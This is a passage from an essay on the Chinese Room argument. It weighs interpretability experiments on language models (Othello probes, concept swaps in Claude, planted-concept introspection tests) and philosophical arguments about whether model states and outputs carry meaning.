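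To test whether the model uses its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry", you can push that state towards falsehood and ask whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. The effect is often harder to predict, because true beliefs are as useful to a liar as to an honest speaker. Herrmann and Levinstein don't list misrepresentation separately, because anything that tags sentences as true or false can tag one wrongly.

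Book 2 doesn't come close to having beliefs by this standard. Its marks are accurate and the operator uses them, but learning to read the circle doesn't help you read the star, and you can't predict from either mark how the room would treat a claim about the soup. But the standard would be too demanding as a general definition of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require inner tags, and they designed their conditions for systems whose insides are easier to examine than their behaviour.

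### What the circle means

If the circle represents eating, Book 2 gives the room a little concept linkage for the Chinese word for "eat", and Book 1 gives it none. But the circle might stand for something that merely goes with eating. Suppose the hamburger is delicious in all four stories in which the man eats it and burnt in the other four, and the operator writes a circle whenever he finds the character for "delicious". The circle could then mean "he ate it" or "it was delicious", which is the same problem as with the horse and the cow on a dark night.

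Investigators could try a new story in which the hamburger is delicious but a fire alarm rings before the man takes a bite. The operator writes a circle, and the room answers that the man ate. You could read the circle as "he ate it", which is wrong, or as "it was delicious", which is right, though the rest of Book 2 then leads from it to a bad conclusion. How the operator uses the circle supports the first reading, but how he produces it supports the second. The test for misrepresentation does not help you decide between them, because you have to choose a reading before you can say whether the circle is mistaken.

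Harding accepts that her criteria don't settle what a state represents, and that when investigators can't separate two properties, there may be no fact about which one the state represents. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case in the visual cortex. A cell that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and part of a texture, and it could represent any of the three.

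More stories can at least show how crude the mark is. In one, the man feeds his hamburger to his dog and goes home hungry. A circle makes the room answer that the man ate, and a cross makes it answer that the hamburger was still on the plate. Neither mark gives three right answers, because Book 2 uses the same mark for an empty plate and a full stomach. Anyone with the concept of eating can tell these apart, and a better rulebook would need separate marks for them.

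The circle might also be only about the text, and mean that a certain character appears in the story. The 48 questions cannot rule this out, since everything the room receives is text. Harding and Yetman both leave open whether the inner states of language models are about the world or only about language.

On all of these readings, the operator understands neither mark. He could repeat the investigators' experiments and learn to predict every effect of changing the circle, but the circle would still be just another symbol to him.

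## What such tests have found in language models

Language models are good systems for these tests because they answer questions about burnt hamburgers far better than SAM did, and experimenters can read and change every number inside them. They work differently from the rulebook Searle imagined, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters to his argument.

### From the rulebook to the trained network

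A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It replaces each token with a vector of numbers, then adjusts the vector layer by layer to reflect the surrounding text. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "play", whose vector differs between "the children play" and "theatrical play". The model uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

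People write the general procedure but not the weights, the numbers it uses. During training, the model predicts the next word in a huge amount of text, and an automatic method adjusts the weights to improve the predictions, so nobody has to write down that an angry customer leaves no tip. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, so the vector for "hamburger" will probably be closer to the one for "sausage" than to the one for "umbrella". For the operator in the Chinese room, the characters have no such relations, apart from looking more or less alike.

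*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes what training produces as an approximation to how likely each continuation is in a given context. This is not a lookup table. Schüle points out that a table of probabilities for every sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000 could need 10⁵⁰ numbers. Models do sometimes repeat passages from their training text word for word, so they memorise some of it.

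Training sometimes produces a method that is in neither the training data nor the network's design. *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (Kim, 2026) cites one example, an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on the wrap-round addition that Kaernbach's participants learned. Partway through training, the network abruptly began to add using a discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into regular waves.

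### Does the room depend on an old picture?

Kim argues that the Chinese Room gets much of its persuasive force from its picture of how the machine works. Such details matter little in some thought experiments. The choice between one life and five is much the same whether the vehicle is a trolley or a self-driving car. But the image of a man turning the pages of a rulebook makes two assumptions feel natural. The first is that somebody wrote fixed rules for symbols whose only relations are those stated in the book. The second is that the system has no access to what it is processing, so questions about emotions and geography are the same to it. Kim says that neither assumption holds for trained networks.

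Kim does not claim that this refutes Searle. The formal argument may still be sound, but anyone who applies it to a language model needs to support it with something other than the old picture.

This is a plausible explanation of why people find the room convincing, but the operator could also run a language model by hand. Suppose his rulebook contains 100 billion weights, with instructions in English for multiplying and adding. When a slip comes in, he looks up the numbers for each character, does the arithmetic and copies out the character that matches the result. If each weight takes him ten seconds, one character will take more than 30,000 years, and he will still not know afterward that the story is about lunch. Searle's argument does not depend on who wrote the rules, or on whether the symbols are Chinese characters or decimals.

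Language models also don't violate the two assumptions as clearly as Kim suggests. Lin notes that the weights stop changing when training ends, so the basic model you talk to is as fixed as a printed book, though each new message changes what it computes. Kim states the second assumption about the system but illustrates it with the man, who can't tell emotions from geography. Defenders of the systems reply never accepted that the system is as ignorant as the man.

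Kim also proposes dividing understanding into three dimensions: how well a system's inner states reflect the structure of the world, how much access it has to those states, and whether it has experiences. The Chinese Room scores high on experience, because the man is conscious, and close to zero on the other two. Kim concludes that experience alone is not enough for understanding. But the man also knows a great deal about the world and about his own mind, so these scores count his experiences but not his knowledge. A fair judgement of the system has to leave out both, and the room's scores then depend on what is in the rulebook.

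With a trained network, a defender of the systems reply can describe particular inner states and what happens when someone changes them, rather than saying only that the whole system understands.

### A board inside a list of moves

The best-known early experiment used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model usually produced legal moves, even though there are far too many possible games to memorise.

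As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* recounts, Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the model's internal states whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, or about one square per board. So the states carried information about the board, though the model's training data contained only the names of moves.

But the states might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probe might have computed the board from that list. To check, experimenters edited the part of the state that the probe read, for example to change a disc from black to white. This changed the model's moves, which is evidence that it was using the information about the board.

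After an edit to its internal state, the model plays as if a white disc were on a square where the real game has a black one. If that state represents the board, it now does so incorrectly. It is less clear that the state is about discs on a board, because anything with the same pattern of 64 places and the same rules would fit it equally well, just as the operator's symbols fitted both chess and the stock market.

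Models trained on ordinary text have a richer connection with the world. Kim describes work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that a linear probe could read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical events from the inner states of Llama-2 models. When they altered the relevant neurons, the models' answers about space and time changed systematically. The models had learned this from sentences people wrote about real cities, often ones they had visited. The models' states therefore depend on the cities, but only through what people wrote.

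### Swapping a spider for an ant

To answer some questions, you have to think of something that neither the question nor the answer mentions. For example, to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", you first need to think of a spider. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looked for these unspoken steps in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models.

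They called their method the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to a vector in the middle of the model would affect the vectors in the final layer, from which the model gets its next word. For each layer *ℓ*, they averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*.

Here *h*_ℓ,*t* is the vector at layer *ℓ* and position *t* in the text, and *t*′ is the same position or any later one. Combining *J*_ℓ with the model's table for turning final vectors into words gives each word a direction at each layer. A vector that points strongly in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later. Averaging picks out a general tendency to say the word rather than an effect found in only one sentence.

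When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence about legs, "spider" appeared in its middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions. For instance, a vector with 3 units of spider and 0.5 of ant would become one with 0.5 of spider and 3 of ant, with the rest unchanged. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

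They repeated this with 50 questions of the same kind, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. After the swap, the answer that fit the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. General disruption can't easily explain so many fitting answers, since damaging the model wouldn't be expected to make it produce the number of legs on an ant.

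A more serious worry is that the spider direction might partly encode the number 8, and the ant direction the number 6, so that the swap would change the answer without any step about an animal. The researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the animal before it worked out the number.

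In another test, the researchers found the concept without the lens, by averaging the model's inner states over several texts that implied the same unspoken thing through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then divided this average into a small part that the lens could read and a large remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the small part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped this swap from affecting the part the lens could read. So different clues led the model to the same usable state, just as Book 2's operator would write a circle for several different stories about a man who ate.

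If a state represents something, it should also affect the answers to several questions. The researchers took prompts that mentioned France and asked for its capital, its language or its continent. In each case they replaced the model's state for "France" with its state for "China", and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%, and in 101 when they doubled its strength.

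Book 2 would have scored 100%. Most failures occurred when the original concept was already weak in the lens, especially with number words. The researchers say the model might handle small numbers elsewhere, or its states for them might not align with the directions for the words. The lens can name a state only with a single token from the model's vocabulary, so it would miss a concept that no single token names.

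Another of their examples is close to Searle's scenario. The researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of the character for "small", and it answered with the character for "big". In the model's middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. When the researchers replaced the two English words with "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese character for "long".

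A state labelled with the English word "big" helped Claude produce a Chinese answer, whereas the English concepts of the operator in Searle's room have no effect on the Chinese answers. This is evidence of concept linkage in Rapaport's sense. It does not show that Claude translates everything into English and back, because the lens has to label a state with some word, even if the state belongs to no particular language. Searle would say that the state labelled "big" is just another symbol manipulated without understanding.

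### Information the model has but does not use

The same swap can change one answer and leave another unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short Spanish passages that never named the language. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at about the same rate whatever task came next. They then swapped it for "French".

When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it continued in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish. The same pattern appeared with eight passages.

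So the altered state did not determine which language the model wrote in. A probe would have found information about the language in every case, but the model used that state only for some tasks. Harding was therefore wise to apply her criteria relative to a task. A model might have concept linkage for "hamburger" when asked what is in one, but produce the next line of a restaurant story without using that link.

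In another experiment, the model continued a text and started new lines at about the right width, so something in it must keep track of how many characters each line has. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When the researchers asked how wide the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. A swap that turned numbers in the forties into numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65 but did not affect where it broke its lines.

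They also removed the ten strongest words in the lens at each position, over a band of layers, but kept the words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, the model's score on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. It still did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging the mood of a text and finding an answer in a passage it had just read. A critic who says that language models rely on shallow associations could therefore be right about many of their answers, but not all.

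### Planting a concept

Researchers can also add a concept to a model's inner states and ask whether the model detects it. Kim describes experiments in which Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added the vector for a concrete noun, such as "telescopes" or "zeppelins", to a model's inner states while it was processing an unrelated text. He then checked whether the model's output reported an unusual thought and identified its subject.

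The best model did so about 20% of the time, with the strength and place of the addition chosen to suit it. A figure like this means little unless you know how often the model would have named the same concept anyway. Kim writes the comparison as

Pr(report of *c* | add α*v*_c) > Pr(report of *c* | add α*v*_random),

where *v*_c is the vector for the concept, *v*_random is a random vector of similar size, and α sets the strength. The model passed, because random vectors hardly ever led it to name the concept. Kim adds that the results varied a good deal between concepts and situations, and that nobody had independently reviewed the paper.

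However, a model could pass without noticing the added concept, because adding "telescope" strongly enough may simply make it say "telescope". Another experiment partly answers this objection. Lindsey inserted a word the model had not chosen into its reply, and the model called it a mistake. When he also added the matching concept to the model's earlier states, it accepted the word as its own. The model seems to have checked the reply against something internal, though Kim accepts that there is no direct evidence of one internal state representing another.

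In one variant, Gurnee and colleagues began the model's reply with the claim that it had detected a planted thought. When they had planted nothing, the model was most likely to say that the thought was about an elephant. This false report had a cause, since "elephant" was already strong in the lens while the model was reading the instructions. When they planted "lightning" there instead, the model reported lightning, without saying the word earlier in its reply. In most trials it named whatever they had planted. This shows that the planted state affected what the model said, but not that the model could tell whether a thought had been planted, since the researchers had already put that claim into its reply.

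Other evidence is less favourable. Song and colleagues asked 21 models about their own linguistic knowledge. A model's answers predicted its own word probabilities no better than they predicted a similar model's. Kim replies that these models were less capable than Lindsey's and that the two tests measure different things. Both points are reasonable, but nobody will know whether the most capable models would pass Song's test until somebody gives it to them.

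A state can be about something without any of this, since people often act on beliefs they have not noticed. The planted-concept experiments are better evidence on whether we can trust a model's account of itself than on whether its states are about anything. If a virtual mind said in Chinese that it knew what a hamburger was, it would be giving such an account.

### How the experiments score

The table applies Harding's three criteria to these results.

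| State | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board | Yes: probes misread 1.7% of squares | Yes: edits change the moves | An edited state is false of the real game |
| Places and dates in Llama-2 | Yes: a linear probe can read them | Yes: altering the neurons changes the answers | An altered state would put a city in the wrong place |
| Unspoken step, such as "spider" | Yes: the word appears in the lens | Yes, in 54% to 70% of trials | After the swap, the answer is wrong but fits the new concept |
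| Language of a passage | Yes, in every task | Only for naming the language and reasoning about it | After the swap, the model calls Spanish French |
| Planted concept | It carries none about the text, because the experimenter put it there | In about 20% of trials at best | Unclear: the report is true of the model's state, but nothing in the text is about telescopes |

The evidence for information and use is strong in several of these cases, but the evidence for misrepresentation is weaker because the experimenters created the error in all of them. A more convincing experiment would start from a mistake the model made on its own. For example, a model might answer that the animal that spins webs has six legs, while the lens shows "ant". If changing "ant" to "spider" corrected that answer and others about the same animal, it would be natural to say that the model had the wrong animal in mind.

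Anthropic makes Claude and also carried out many of these experiments, so replication by others is important. Anthropic reports that Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the workspace findings on a model with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. These replications make it less likely that the results are peculiar to Claude, though neither repeats the whole study.

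Gurnee and colleagues named their paper after global workspace theory, the theory that most of what the brain does is unconscious and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many processes can use. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains reactions that Anthropic invited. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it enter the workspace. They welcomed the study as a landmark, but pointed out that Claude has no body, no lasting memory of its past and little of the self-sustaining activity found in brains.

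If they are right about consciousness, a program might be able to meet Searle's standard, though he would deny it. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors are more doubtful in the same collection. They say the evidence for a workspace is not conclusive, partly because it does not show that Claude contains the separate specialised modules that a workspace is supposed to connect. They also think a workspace might produce experience only under further conditions that all humans happen to meet, such as being made of living cells. Searle could accept the results of every experiment in the study and still make this second argument.

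### From structure to reference

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet the conditions that the main philosophical theories set for representation. They discuss five:

1. inner states carry information about the world;
2. those states help to cause what the system does;
3. the system reasons with them in ways we would recognise from ordinary beliefs;
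4. relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent;
5. the states came to carry this information through a process of selection, such as evolution.

They argue that language models satisfy all five and that the evidence for inner representations is therefore strong. They are less sure about beliefs and desires, because these also require stable dispositions to act. A model that answers as if it wanted a hamburger, and a moment later as if it didn't, would have no definite desire for one. They found some signs of this stability in the way models play games, but not enough to decide whether models have beliefs and desires.

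The experiments support the first two conditions best. The fourth is easier to meet than it sounds. Kim expresses it as a mapping *f* from things in the world to inner states such that

*R*_Z(*f*(*w*ᵢ), *f*(*w*ⱼ)) ≈ *R*_W(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ),

where *R*_W measures how two things in the world are related and *R*_Z how the matching states are related. For example, the states for "hamburger" and "sausage" should be closer to each other than either is to the state for "soup". But three towns could have the same distances between them. The match is good evidence that the model has picked up a pattern, but it can't determine by itself what the pattern is of.

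Kim's evidence that models do capture the world's structure is also indirect. Huh and colleagues found that models trained on pictures and models trained on text develop more similar inner structures as they improve. Kim argues that the world best explains this, since it is what the pictures and the text have in common. This is reasonable, but the study compared models with each other, not with the world. In 2026, Gröger and colleagues found that the overall similarity shrank considerably once they corrected for the size of the networks, but the same concepts still tended to be neighbours in different models.

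The fifth condition could do more to connect a model's states to things in the world. Training is a kind of selection, because it keeps the changes that improve a model's predictions. But it selects for predicting what people write, not for dealing with hamburgers, so it has the same limitation as the improvements to the rules in Searle's room.

Mollo and Millière call the difficulty the "vector grounding problem", a version of Harnad's symbol grounding problem for systems that work with vectors. According to Kim, they stress that it is still an open question how tracking a structure relates to meaning. Schüle thinks the further training that companies give a model after it has learned to predict text changes the model's output without much affecting its representations, and he cites Mollo and Millière as disagreeing.

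This later training could matter on a historical standard. People rate the model's answers, and the company adjusts the weights to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Lin says raters look for answers that are helpful, harmless or honest. If they check claims about hamburgers and mark down the false ones, hamburgers themselves have some influence on which states survive. But if they reward answers only for sounding right, the training selects for that instead.

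### Can the model's words mean anything?

The words a model prints might be about hamburgers even if none of its inner states are. Kim discusses a 2025 paper by Borg, who argues that a model's words have real meaning because they belong to an existing practice of communication. Similarly, you can ask a waiter what is in the rémoulade without knowing what rémoulade is, and your question is still about rémoulade because other people know. Borg distinguishes this kind of meaning from original intentionality and suggests that it may make no sense to say that the models understand.

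If Borg is right, the operator's slips of paper are also about hamburgers. This may not be surprising, because Searle always accepted that the Chinese answers have derived intentionality for people who can read them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny the models even that. They argue as follows:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if there are suitable intentions behind it.
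2. Language models cannot plausibly have such intentions.
3. Therefore their outputs are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window and mistakes it for the flying animal. She says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call what she said false, because she meant the animal. If so, her intention determines what she said, rather than the words or their most natural reading. The same applies to "She was wearing her red glasses" when two women have just been mentioned, and to "There is something in the boot", where "boot" means footwear in Toronto but may mean the trunk of a car in London.

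They extend this beyond ambiguous words. Marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves, and a community could have used any of them differently. Conventions give words their usual meanings, but a speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply on each occasion.

This is a problem for Borg. If Sita repeats what someone else said about a bat without knowing which kind they meant, she can borrow their meaning, so her report means whatever they meant. But a model has learned "bat" from millions of people, some writing about caves and others about cricket, so it isn't obvious whose meaning it borrows. Borg could reply that the rest of the conversation usually makes this clear, though Sita's case was meant to show that the obvious reading can be wrong.

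Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument has the odd consequence that Block's unintelligent machine probably says meaningful things, while a cleverer rulebook that works out its own answers in the room says nothing meaningful. The machine's programmers wrote its replies in advance and intended something by each one, but nobody has ever thought of the sentences the rulebook prints. Hattiangadi and Schoubye might accept this, since a recorded message also means what the person who recorded it meant. They also grant that people can learn true things from meaningless outputs, as you can learn a tree's age from its rings.

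The second premise is easier to question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that models lack the right attitudes because of how they are trained and process information, and because they learn only from text. But a model's vector for "bat" changes with the context, just as its vector for "play" does. Suppose a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window" in the middle of a story, and the lens shows "animal". If experimenters replace that with "cricket", and the next sentence has someone reaching for their pads instead of opening the window to let the bat out, then an internal state of the model determined which kind of bat the story was about. Sita's intention determines the same thing for her sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a state can steer the next sentence without being an intention to talk about animals, because such an intention must itself be about animals.
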